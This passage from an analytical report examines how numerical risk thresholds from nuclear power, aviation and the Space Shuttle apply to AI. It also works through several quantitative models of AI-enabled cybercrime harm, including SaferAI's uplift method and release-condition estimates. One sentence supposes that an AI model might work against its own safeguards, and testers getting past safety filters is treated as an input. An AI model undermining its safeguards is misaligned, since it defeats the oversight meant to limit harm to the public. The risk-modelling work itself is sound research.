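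The guide deals sensibly with noise near a limit. The lines between regions are "intentionally blurry", and estimates closer to a line get more analysis and review. An owner compares the mean of the estimated distribution with the cut-offs, then checks whether other reasonable assumptions would change the result. The NRC admits in the guide that every estimate leaves some things out, such as the effect of how well an organisation runs its plant. Partly for that reason, the owner must also show that the change preserves several independent layers of protection, whatever the calculated risk. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed", as opposed to a "risk-based" one that would rely on the numbers alone.

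All these cut-offs apply to core damage or a release of radiation, events that can lead to harm but aren't measured in deaths or dollars. A comparable limit for AI might apply to the yearly probability that somebody uses a model to break into a power grid, without an estimate of how much harm a blackout would cause.

### Limits in aviation and in Britain

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, and regulators derived it from the accident record. Large aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a baseline of one in 10 million. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could destroy it, and divided the baseline by 100. Doing the same for an AI model would require a baseline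 risk and a rough estimate of how many ways the model could cause a catastrophe.

Even in aviation, some requirements ignore probability. An aircraft must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Regulators also don't ask manufacturers for the failure rate of software. Under the industry's standard, DO-178C, software gets one of five levels according to how bad its failure would be, and higher levels require more checks. The industry with the best-known numerical limit therefore uses tiers for software, which is awkward for advocates of probabilities because AI models are software too.

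Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out a third arrangement in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, first published in 1988. For a member of the public, a risk of death above about one in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and below about one in a million it is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator just below the upper limit still has a lot of work to do, so the regulator doesn't need to treat 0.9 in 10,000 as fine and 1.1 in 10,000 as intolerable.

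The British figures would need changing for AI because they limit each individual's risk. If everybody on Earth, about 8 billion people, faced a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, which few people would call broadly acceptable. But the British limits are numerical, unlike Google DeepMind's "severe scale". Koessler and colleagues write that regulators very rarely set risk thresholds in words alone.

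### The Space Shuttle

NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s and then relied on them less because the results were so uncertain, but it still had estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster, and described their answers in an appendix to the official investigation. Working engineers said roughly one in 100, while managers said one in 100,000, which would mean losing one shuttle, on average, in 274 years of daily launches.

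NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about one in 68. The engineers' estimate of the risk was close to that rate, while the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 1,500.

A better estimate was available before the accident. A safety officer at the launch site had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about one in 25, and guessed that special care might reduce this to one in 100. The managers had no such record to support their figure of one in 100,000. They reasoned, more or less, that a flight with people on board had to be very reliable. In effect, they assumed what they needed to be true. An AI company with a model to sell could easily do the same. A tier would not have prevented the managers' mistake, since anyone who believed their figure would have rated the shuttle Low. But one in 100,000 looks like the result of a calculation, and outsiders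 are unlikely to catch the error unless they can see how someone arrived at the number.

### Fixed guarantees in five industries

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that all five combine fixed requirements with probabilities, in very different proportions:

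| Industry | Fixed element | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Survive a list of accidents under pessimistic assumptions | Risk models with thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | Climb safely after an engine failure at take-off | Likelihood and severity ratings for hazards |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, largely ignoring likelihood | Simulated yearly losses in dollars, mainly for insurance |
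| Finance | Stress tests against a set recession or market fall | Losses that a bank should rarely exceed, and the average loss beyond that point |
| US Navy submarines | Verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight | Only for new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The submarine programme does not accept probabilistic assessments as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them.

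Most of the team work at SaferAI, which campaigns for numerical estimates, so it is to their credit that they gave so much weight to the alternative. The pattern holds a little less well than they suggest, because a severity score for a software flaw provides no guarantee and is closer to a tier than to an engine-failure test.

Touzet and colleagues also argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that regulators should require proof that it is. None of the five industries has such proof. A design-basis test shows that a plant survives the accidents on a list, and in 1966 the list turned out to omit a way that an accident could breach the containment. Touzet and colleagues accept that nobody can supply such proof for current AI models, which have no separate parts to test and too many possible uses to list. They want more research into systems whose safety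 could be proved.

### Pumps and adversaries

The Reactor Safety Study had almost no data on meltdowns, but it could build its estimates from data on pumps, valves and power supplies. AI risk estimates have less to build on, because a model's weights don't divide into components with known failure rates. For misuse, the uncertain parts mostly concern people, such as how many attackers there are and how skilled they are. Touzet and colleagues note that organisations often keep quiet about attacks, so even the record of past cybercrime is thin.

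Unlike a pump, an attacker can also adapt, for example by waiting until a backup has failed. Suppose a company has three weak points, where an attack would succeed 1%, 1% and 20% of the time. An attacker who picked one at random would succeed about 7% of the time, but one who had studied the company would succeed 20% of the time. If the company then fixed the worst weakness, the attacker might go after another company.

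The NRC treats deliberate attacks differently from accidents. To assess failures in a plant's guards, fences and similar protections, inspectors use a "deterministic, logic-flow chart", according to the NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026). The plant must be able to defend itself against the design basis threat, a fixed description of an attacking force. Cybersecurity findings have a separate process. So the regulator that went furthest with probabilities does not use core damage frequencies to judge a plant's physical security. This counts against copying its colour bands for AI misuse. It counts less against using probabilities for AI accidents, where nobody is looking for the weakest point, unless the AI model is working against its safeguards.

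AI models are also replaced much sooner than reactors. Reactors run for decades, so analysts can correct an estimate as failures accumulate. The NRC can take up to 255 days to decide the colour rating of a serious finding, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a newer model in less than eleven weeks.

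## How is an expected-harm estimate built from tests of a model?

AI misuse has no failure rates like those for pumps and valves, so estimates of its harm have to rely on test scores, patchy records of past attacks and expert judgement. SaferAI has published a method for combining these into a figure in dollars per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) divides the method into six steps: choose scenarios, split them into factors, set a baseline, choose key risk indicators, estimate the uplift, and combine the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

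### Scenarios and factors

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. SaferAI counted 560 possible combinations in cybersecurity. It dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and favoured attacks that have been common in the past and that AI is likely to affect. Nine fairly narrow scenarios remained. One covers ransomware attacks by capable criminal groups on small businesses. The attackers get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal and encrypt the victim's files, and threaten to publish them.

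Murray and colleagues then split each scenario into four factors and multiply them:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They measure all harm in dollars, so the results can't be compared directly with a limit on deaths.

The probability of success is the hardest factor to estimate as a single number, so the team breaks it into the steps of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics. An attacker has to complete every step (an AND gate), so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a gang has a 50% chance of getting into a network, an 80% chance of then running its own software there, a 50% chance of taking over an administrator's account, and a 25% chance of encrypting the files before being stopped. (These figures, like the others in this example, are invented.) Each probability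 assumes that the gang has completed the previous steps. Multiplied together, they give the attack a 5% chance of success.

An OR gate covers a step that the attacker can complete by more than one route. If a stolen password works one time in three and a software flaw works one time in four, and the two are independent, the gang fails at both half the time (2/3 × 3/4) and gets in the other half. Sometimes an attacker can try only one route, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the target. The team calls this a CHOICE gate, and the gang's chance of getting in would then be at most one in three.

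Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but splitting an attack into them can introduce errors. An expert judging whether a state can break into a ministry can draw on the record of such break-ins. If the expert has to judge each technique separately, they must imagine a particular attack and will miss some routes that a real attacker would find. Two experts may also imagine different attacks, and the product of their answers may then not describe any real one.

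### The baseline

The baseline risk is the harm that the same attackers would do with little or no help from AI. SaferAI's team estimated it from government and police reports, security companies' figures and case studies, mostly covering the previous two or three years. Attackers rarely describe their failures, so data on the success rates of individual steps are especially scarce. Several of the team's published estimates for small-business ransomware carry the warning "source material is weak".

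A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasoning to match. The reviewer who received this version objected to all three changes. This is encouraging, but the team had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and two of the objections were mild. For example, when the team raised the chance of running malicious software from 50% to 85%, the reviewer called this "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, the false value would have raised the scenario's expected harm by about 70%, and even the reviewer's correction would have left it 20% above the original.

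Baselines will probably get harder to measure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They expect attacks made without AI to become difficult to find, as attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders can't see.

### From a test score to a factor

A key risk indicator supplies the evidence about what an AI model adds. The most direct evidence would come from studies that compare people's performance with and without AI, but these are expensive, and each applies to one AI model that will soon be out of date. So SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that anybody can run on a new AI model. It looked at two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, which SaferAI ranks by how long the fastest human team took.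 BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them, and an AI model has to find, exploit or repair each flaw.

To estimate uplift, the team picks about five tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard. For each task, it asks experts how often the attackers would complete a given step with help from an AI model if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. "Reliably" means more than nine times in ten. In the invented example, experts might put the gang's chance of encrypting the files at 25% without AI, 40% with a model that can solve the middle task, and 60% with one that can solve the hardest.

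These answers form a curve that links test performance to a factor in the risk model. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can find the hardest task it solves and read the factor's new value off the curve without going back to the experts. If the AI model solves the middle task, the gang's overall success rate rises from 5% to 8%.

This mapping is the least certain part of the method, because nobody has data on how benchmark scores relate to crime. Murray and colleagues found the largest effect of existing AI in the phishing scenario, which depends on social engineering, or tricking people into giving something away. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so somebody had to guess how well an AI model that solves hacking puzzles would write deceptive emails. The guess may be reasonable, because AI abilities tend to improve together, but the test score contributes little to it.

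### Combining uncertain answers

Experts don't know any of these values exactly, so they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. The team fits a curve to each answer. For probabilities it uses a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities such as damage it uses a PERT distribution, a form of the Beta that runs from a lowest value a to a highest value b and peaks at m. Its average is:

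mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks a successful attack most likely costs $0.3 million, but could cost as little as $0.1 million or as much as $1.7 million. The mean is $0.5 million, well above the best guess, so multiplying the best guesses would underestimate the expected harm.

A computer then combines the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. Each round uses only one expert's answers, because someone who thinks AI is very useful to criminals will probably give high figures for every factor. Suppose one expert thinks that AI changes nothing, and another thinks that it triples both the number of attacks and their success rate. With a baseline of $50 million, their totals are $50 million and $450 million, which average $250 million. If the computer drew each factor from a random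 expert, half the rounds would give $150 million, which neither expert believes, and the average would fall to $200 million.

The spread of the results reflects how unsure the experts are about the average harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. For a common crime this matters little, because the total harm from hundreds of attacks stays fairly close to its average. For a rare one, the spread can be very misleading. If sabotage of a power grid has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. Experts who agreed on those figures would produce a narrow spread around $100 million, and a reader could easily conclude that damage above $1 billion was impossible, when the probability of exceeding that amount is 1% a year. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that would separate these kinds of uncertainty, but they left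 it out to keep the first version simple.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, and that AI changes all four factors as follows:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 19% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 23% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 48% |
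| Damage per success | $0.5 million | $0.55 million | 1.1 | 10% |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$50 million** | **$132 million** | **2.64** | **100%** |

Without AI, the gangs make 2,000 attempts and succeed 100 times. With AI, they make 3,000 attempts and succeed 240 times. None of the four factors doubles, but expected harm rises 2.64-fold, an uplift of $82 million a year.

The last column uses logarithms. In dollars, the contribution of each factor depends on the order in which somebody changes them. If the success rate rises first, it adds $30 million (60% of $50 million). If it rises last, after the other three have brought the total to $82.5 million, it adds $49.5 million. Logarithms remove the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. The share for the success rate is:

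ln 1.6 / ln 2.64 = 0.470 / 0.971 = 48%

Murray and colleagues derive this way of dividing the uplift from Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. A factor's share can differ from the amount of uplift that a defence against it would remove. For example, a defence that cancelled the rise in the success rate would lower the expected harm to $82.5 million, removing 60% of the uplift, although that rise's share is 48%.

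### The nine cyber scenarios

SaferAI ran each scenario at three levels: no significant use of AI, the best results on the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks as of October 2025, and an AI model that can solve every task in both. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of Cybench, and a version of OpenAI's Codex had solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The attacker levels below range from 1 (an amateur) to 5 (one of the most capable states).

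| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Higher (the largest rise) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small businesses | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large businesses | 3 | Lower |
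| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

Nine human specialists estimated the uplift for small-business ransomware. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model made the estimates, answering as five invented specialists.

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios at late-2025 capability, and the estimates were higher still for an AI model that solves every benchmark task. Sometimes a single obstacle explained the difference. For sabotage of large infrastructure, the simulated experts thought existing AI could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks on software, but such a model probably could.

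No factor mattered most in every scenario, and the factor that mattered most in one could be unimportant in another or even have the opposite effect. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, partly because more attempts bring more risk of arrest. Neither amateurs nor states consistently got more help from AI. If these results are roughly right, a company that tests mainly for one ability, such as finding zero-day flaws, will miss much of the harm, because an AI model could add to phishing losses without finding any such flaws.

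The team also paired small targets with large ones to see whether AI would let attackers move to better-defended victims. It found no clear sign of this in the ransomware scenarios. In the infrastructure scenarios, more attackers turned to large sites as AI improved, but successful attacks grew less there than at small sites.

The two decreases are suspicious, since a gang that found AI unhelpful could stop using it. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations, and both probably contribute. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of 2025 would sometimes slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. They also gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same.

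Suppose the baseline for damage runs from $0.1 million to $10 million, with a best guess of $0.5 million. The PERT formula gives a mean of about $2 million. A simulated expert who expects no change might repeat the best guess but give a narrower range, from $0.3 million to $1 million. The mean is then $0.55 million, so expected harm appears to fall by 73% even though the expert predicted no change. According to the team, the same two effects lowered individual factors in three of the other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed those falls.

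The team calls the results illustrative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. It thinks comparisons between scenarios or factors can still help people set priorities. That seems reasonable where the differences are large, but the two decreases show that even the direction of a result can depend on how wide a range somebody gave.

### What the estimates leave out

The four factors probably depend on one another in ways that the risk models ignore. More gangs would presumably try an attack if it worked more often. Suppose there are equally likely to be 80 gangs with a 4% success rate or 160 gangs with a 12% success rate. The averages are 120 gangs and 8%, as in the worked example, but the expected harm is $154 million instead of $132 million, because the high values occur together. Taking all the values from one expert at a time captures some of this dependence,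 but only where the experts disagree.

AI abilities also tend to rise together, so an AI model that writes good malicious software is probably good at hiding it. Estimating every such link would be impractical because the number of pairs grows quickly as factors are added. Jackson and colleagues point out in the workshop paper that five factors make ten pairs and ten factors make 45.

Attackers may also use a route that nobody thought of. Risk models of this kind normally include a leak term, a small probability that the outcome happens through a pathway missing from the diagram, but SaferAI's team set it to zero for simplicity. The nine scenarios also cover only part of cybercrime, and the rules for choosing them favour attacks that have happened before. People at the workshop suggested that many estimates of this kind are in effect lower bounds on the total risk.

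Other simplifications raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario uses AI, that safeguards don't hinder them, and that defenders don't respond. The estimate for one scenario could therefore be too high even if the nine scenarios together add up to much less than the total harm. They left out safeguards because determined attackers can currently get around them, but they suggest adding a multiplier for the chance of unrestricted access. If only a quarter of the gangs in the worked example got such access, the uplift would fall from $82 million to about $20 million.

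Rare disasters get too little weight because the experts give a range around an average, and it is hard to judge intuitively how much a very unlikely event adds to an average. Suppose that one successful attack in 10,000 spreads out of control and does $5 billion in damage. That adds $0.5 million to the average damage per successful attack. With 240 successful attacks a year, it nearly doubles the expected annual harm, from $132 million to $252 million. Yet such a disaster would happen only about once in 40 years, so an expert could study every attack of the past decade and still leave it out of the estimate. The team accepts that its method probably underestimates this kind of harm and recommends modelling it separately. It also says that decision-makers may prefer an exceedance probability (the chance that harm exceeds a given amount) to an expected harm.

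The risk models also don't account for attackers and defenders reacting to each other, which they do quickly in practice. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, was once known for both stealing and encrypting its victims' files, but now it increasingly just steals them. The team left out new defences because it thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster. That may not stay true for a whole year, and defenders can use the same AI models to find and repair flaws.

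Attacks that don't yet happen pose a different problem. If no amateurs attack uranium-processing plants, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Somebody would have to choose a number without any record of past attacks to base it on. Loss of control over an AI model can't happen without AI, so it has no AI-free baseline. SaferAI believes its method can extend to loss of control, biological weapons and large-scale manipulation, but it has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

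### When a benchmark runs out

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench benchmark in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in the autumn of 2025. By mid-2026, the best AI models could solve almost all of it.

The curves that link Cybench to the factors stop at its hardest task. In the invented example, an AI model that solves this task gives the gang a 60% chance of encrypting the files. A far more capable model released a year later would get the same 60%, because the experts never considered anything beyond that task. The estimates for factors that depend on Cybench would therefore stay the same even as the danger grew. The top of the curve would still be a useful rough minimum for newer models, if the experts were right about it.

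SaferAI's rule is to use only unsaturated benchmarks, so Cybench would probably no longer qualify. Replacing it means ranking the new tasks by difficulty and asking the experts for new estimates. The small-business ransomware scenario needed 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and Murray and colleagues say that the process takes weeks or months. New AI models can come out just as quickly, so a mapping from human experts could be out of date almost as soon as it is finished. This is a large part of the appeal of simulated experts.

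Changing the benchmark may also change the estimate for the same AI model. In SaferAI's study, experts' estimates of uplift rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. The team couldn't tell whether BountyBench was more relevant to the study's factors or simply covered a wider range of difficulty. So if a company switched benchmarks between two releases, its estimate of expected harm could jump without any change in the danger. To separate the effect of the switch from a real change in danger, the company would have to run both AI models on both benchmarks for at least one release, while the old benchmark was still able to measure a difference between them.

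### Working back from a threshold

SaferAI starts with an attack and traces the harm it would cause. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, starts instead by defining an intolerable outcome and works back to the conditions that would cause it.

Jackson and colleagues propose building the estimate with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a few possible states and a table of their probabilities, which depend on the states of the variables with arrows pointing to it. SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones that mostly multiply values along a chain. Jackson and colleagues want a network that combines test results, threat reports and expert opinion, and that analysts can update when new evidence arrives.

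They sketch a network for phishing, in which the language skill of AI and the quality of email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. They don't calculate a result, so the figures here are invented. Suppose analysts estimate a 30% chance that an AI model writes phishing emails as well as an expert does. Employees open 20% of expert-level emails and 5% of weaker ones, so the chance that an employee opens one is 9.5%. The AI model then passes a test that an expert-level writer would pass 80% of the time and a weaker one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the 30% rises to 63%, and the chance of an opened email rises to about 14.5%. If the employer then installs a filter that stops half of the emails that used to get through, the chance falls to about 7%, which is below the original 9.5% even though the AI model now looks more capable.

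SaferAI's published risk models cannot represent the new filter, because they hold defences fixed. An analyst can also run a Bayesian network backwards, by assuming that AI has crossed the threshold and computing which variables most probably changed.

The Berkeley proposal is much less complete than SaferAI's. Its sample threshold includes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", which is about as vague as the company policies that Jackson and colleagues criticise, and they concede that it keeps some of the same faults. They suggest that the final variable could have states such as Low, Medium, High and Intolerable, which would give a probability for each tier, for example a 12% chance that the risk is already Intolerable. Somebody would still have to define "Intolerable", which they regard as a question for society rather than statisticians.

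Large networks are also hard to fill in. If five variables with three states each point to a sixth, the sixth variable's probability table needs 243 rows (3⁵), and experts would have to supply many of them. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops. It can represent better filters reducing phishing, but not phishers then changing their methods and defenders having to improve the filters again. So although the Berkeley design includes defences, it handles the contest between attackers and defenders only a little better than SaferAI's does.

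The workshop paper has authors from both teams, who expect different decisions to need different risk models. A company deciding whether an AI model has crossed a limit needs a risk model that is clearest near that limit, which is the purpose of the Berkeley network. A risk model that follows the steps of an attack, as SaferAI's do, is needed to decide which defence would do the most good. A lower bound may be good enough for choosing between defences, but a company that compares one with a safety limit could approve an AI model that is well above the limit.

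Several people at the workshop doubted that more detailed risk models would help while the data are so poor. There was more support for building several models and comparing or averaging their results, as weather forecasters do. If two models gave different estimates of annual damage but ranked three defences in the same order, a defender could act on the ranking. The agreement would be less reassuring if both models relied on the same benchmarks and the same few experts. Weather forecasters can also give more weight to the models that have predicted best in the past, but no AI risk model has such a record yet.

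## Can the existing tiers be restated in numbers?

A company can publish estimates of harm and still keep its risk tiers. American nuclear inspectors use colours, each standing for a range of added core damage frequency. An AI company could likewise keep High and Critical and state how much risk each one means. Numbers good enough to use are hard to find, and researchers have looked for them in very different ways.

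### Numbers where possible

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work towards a standard for risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. It defines risk tiers as "categories based on expected harm", with the response to each fixed in advance. OpenAI's High and Critical tiers would not meet this definition, because OpenAI bases them on capability.

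Under the Oxford proposal, a company would define its tiers as an X% chance of Y harm wherever it could model the risk well enough. Where it couldn't, it would write representative scenarios. The top tier would mean that a scenario had fully come true, and lower tiers would mean that parts of it had appeared. The company would use capability thresholds only as a last resort.

Caputo and colleagues think numbers suit cybersecurity best, because it has a baseline to measure against and many attacks get reported. Attackers will also probably use AI on weak targets before strong ones, so small harms should give some warning of large ones. The severity of losing control of an AI model is much harder to estimate, because the possible outcomes vary so widely. Some damage, such as damage to fundamental rights, may be impossible to quantify.

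Mixing methods like this would make tiers hard to compare. "Dangerous" might mean a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage for cyberattacks, but for loss of control it might mean that a scenario has partly occurred. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, notes that good practice is to express different risks on comparable scales, though not necessarily as a single value. It also warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores". A tier openly based on a scenario is probably better than a made-up probability.

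The Oxford group gave only an illustrative example of cut-offs. In it, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm are both acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one are both unacceptable. A single limit on expected harm fits all four judgments only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. If it were a thousand times as bad, the acceptable 1% chance of serious harm would have about ten times the expected harm of the unacceptable 95% chance of minor harm. This is another case of Cox's rank reversal, and anyone setting actual cut-offs will have to check for it.

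The group sensibly proposed handling noise near a limit by giving each tier a safety buffer matched to the measurement error, with larger buffers for higher tiers. Suppose, as before, that the limit is $1 billion a year and that 90% of estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth. If a company had to get an estimate below $333 million to pass, a model whose true figure was exactly $1 billion would pass only 5% of the time. But a model whose true figure was $333 million would fail half the time.

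Tiers based on harm would also treat safeguards differently. Astra stayed Critical after OpenAI added safeguards, because its rating depends on what the model can do. If the rating measured harm, good safeguards could move a model down a tier, and a newly discovered way around them could move it back up without any change in the model. Caputo and colleagues suggest that a company could then work within a risk budget. Knowing what each safeguard costs and how much it reduces the risk, the company could choose the cheapest combination that gets the model under the limit. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards in each tier regardless of cost, which Caputo and colleagues think might be better while nobody can measure safeguards well.

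### Bands instead of single figures

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a way to rate risks that nobody can estimate precisely. They built a spreadsheet that takes an assessor through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. For each of these, the assessor writes scenarios that end in harm, then chooses a band for severity and a band for likelihood over a set period, such as a year. The spreadsheet converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9:

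| Likelihood | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
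| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A ninth likelihood band, for practically impossible events, always gives 0. Assessors can also use other measures of severity, such as money, jobs or environmental damage.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a capable group attempts a certain attack this year. Testers have got past the system's safety filter 30% of the time, and the assessor thinks an attack that gets through has a 10% chance of killing more than 700 people. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 3,300, which falls in the level 4 band. If the filter failed 90% of the time instead, the result would be about 1 in 1,100, which is still level 4. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands for this reason. They think an exact probability for something that has never happened would be false precision,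 and that knowing the order of magnitude is often enough to act on a possible catastrophe.

But the bands are so wide that the levels can mislead. A 1% chance of one death (0.01 expected deaths) is at the bottom of level 4. A 1 in 10,000 chance of just under 3.5 million deaths (almost 350 expected deaths) is near the top of the same level, though its expected toll is about 35,000 times as high. The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order, since it ranks a 1% chance of 20 deaths (0.2 expected deaths) above that second risk, at level 5.

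The dollar scale also appears to contain an error. The first three severity levels equate each death with $10 million in damage, so the fourth, at 40,000 deaths, should start at $400 billion, but the table has $40 billion. An assessor who followed the table would rate a $100 billion loss one severity level too high.

The levels do not add up to a total either. The summary for a system shows the highest level of any scenario, so fifty scenarios at level 5 produce the same summary as one. When members of a team still disagree after discussion, the spreadsheet uses the highest estimate, which guards against complacency but means the result is not an expected value. Wisakanto and colleagues do keep the original bands and the reasoning for every scenario, along with a count of scenarios in each cell, so a reader can see the details that the summary level leaves out.

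Jackson and colleagues call this method "robust and defensible", although Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper. They also write that the field has no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is, even though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to use it. The spreadsheet was still in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. Its levels have no safeguards attached, so a company would have to add them to turn the levels into risk tiers.

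### Cybercrime in dollars

Anterola and colleagues start from the thresholds that companies already have and ask how much harm a model at that level would add in a year. For each type of attack, they multiply attempts, success rate and damage, as SaferAI does, once with AI and once without. They add up the differences and apply a multiplier, s, for how the company releases the model:

added harm = Σ s × (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

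Here N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability of success and h the harm per success, with 1 marking the world with AI and 0 the world without it. This is a shorter version of SaferAI's six-step method that, importantly, leaves out the panel of experts. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and used single values without ranges.

The baseline of $500 billion a year comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts losses at about $200 billion for individuals and another $200 billion for businesses, and extra spending on defence at $100 billion. The loss figures are scaled up to the whole world from surveys of victims in Britain and America, which helps explain the tenfold range around the total.

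Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and five levels of attacker:

| Attackers | Main types of attack | Harm without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (least skilled) | Phishing, common malicious software | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Level 2 | Email fraud, ransomware against small businesses | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Level 3 | Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
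| Level 4 | Attacks using zero-day flaws or a victim's suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Level 5 (states) | Attacks on infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| **Total** | | **$500 billion** | **$67.9 billion** |

The last column is for a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, run on the company's servers. In the phishing row, for example, criminals make 80 million attempts a year without AI, 10% succeed, and each success costs $10,000, which comes to $80 billion. AI is assumed to add another 20% of attempts, or 16 million, and 12% of those succeed, which adds $19.2 billion.

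This calculation counts only the new attempts. It doesn't raise the success rate of the 80 million attempts that criminals would have made anyway, though some of those criminals would surely use AI too. If the existing attackers in the first three levels had the same success rates as the new ones, the total would rise by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion.

The division into ten types is mostly guesswork. Anterola and colleagues chose the values to add up to $500 billion, so the sum is no evidence that any of them is right. For attacks on large companies, they use a 60% success rate because Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs of the simulated network attack. When they instead multiplied the probabilities of the separate steps, mostly taken from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, they got 8.4%. They leave this sevenfold gap unresolved.

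### The effect of release conditions

The total harm added by the same model varies widely depending on who can use it. The table below shows this added harm, in billions of dollars a year, at the low end, middle and high end of the baseline range.

| Release | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
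| Public access through the company's servers | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
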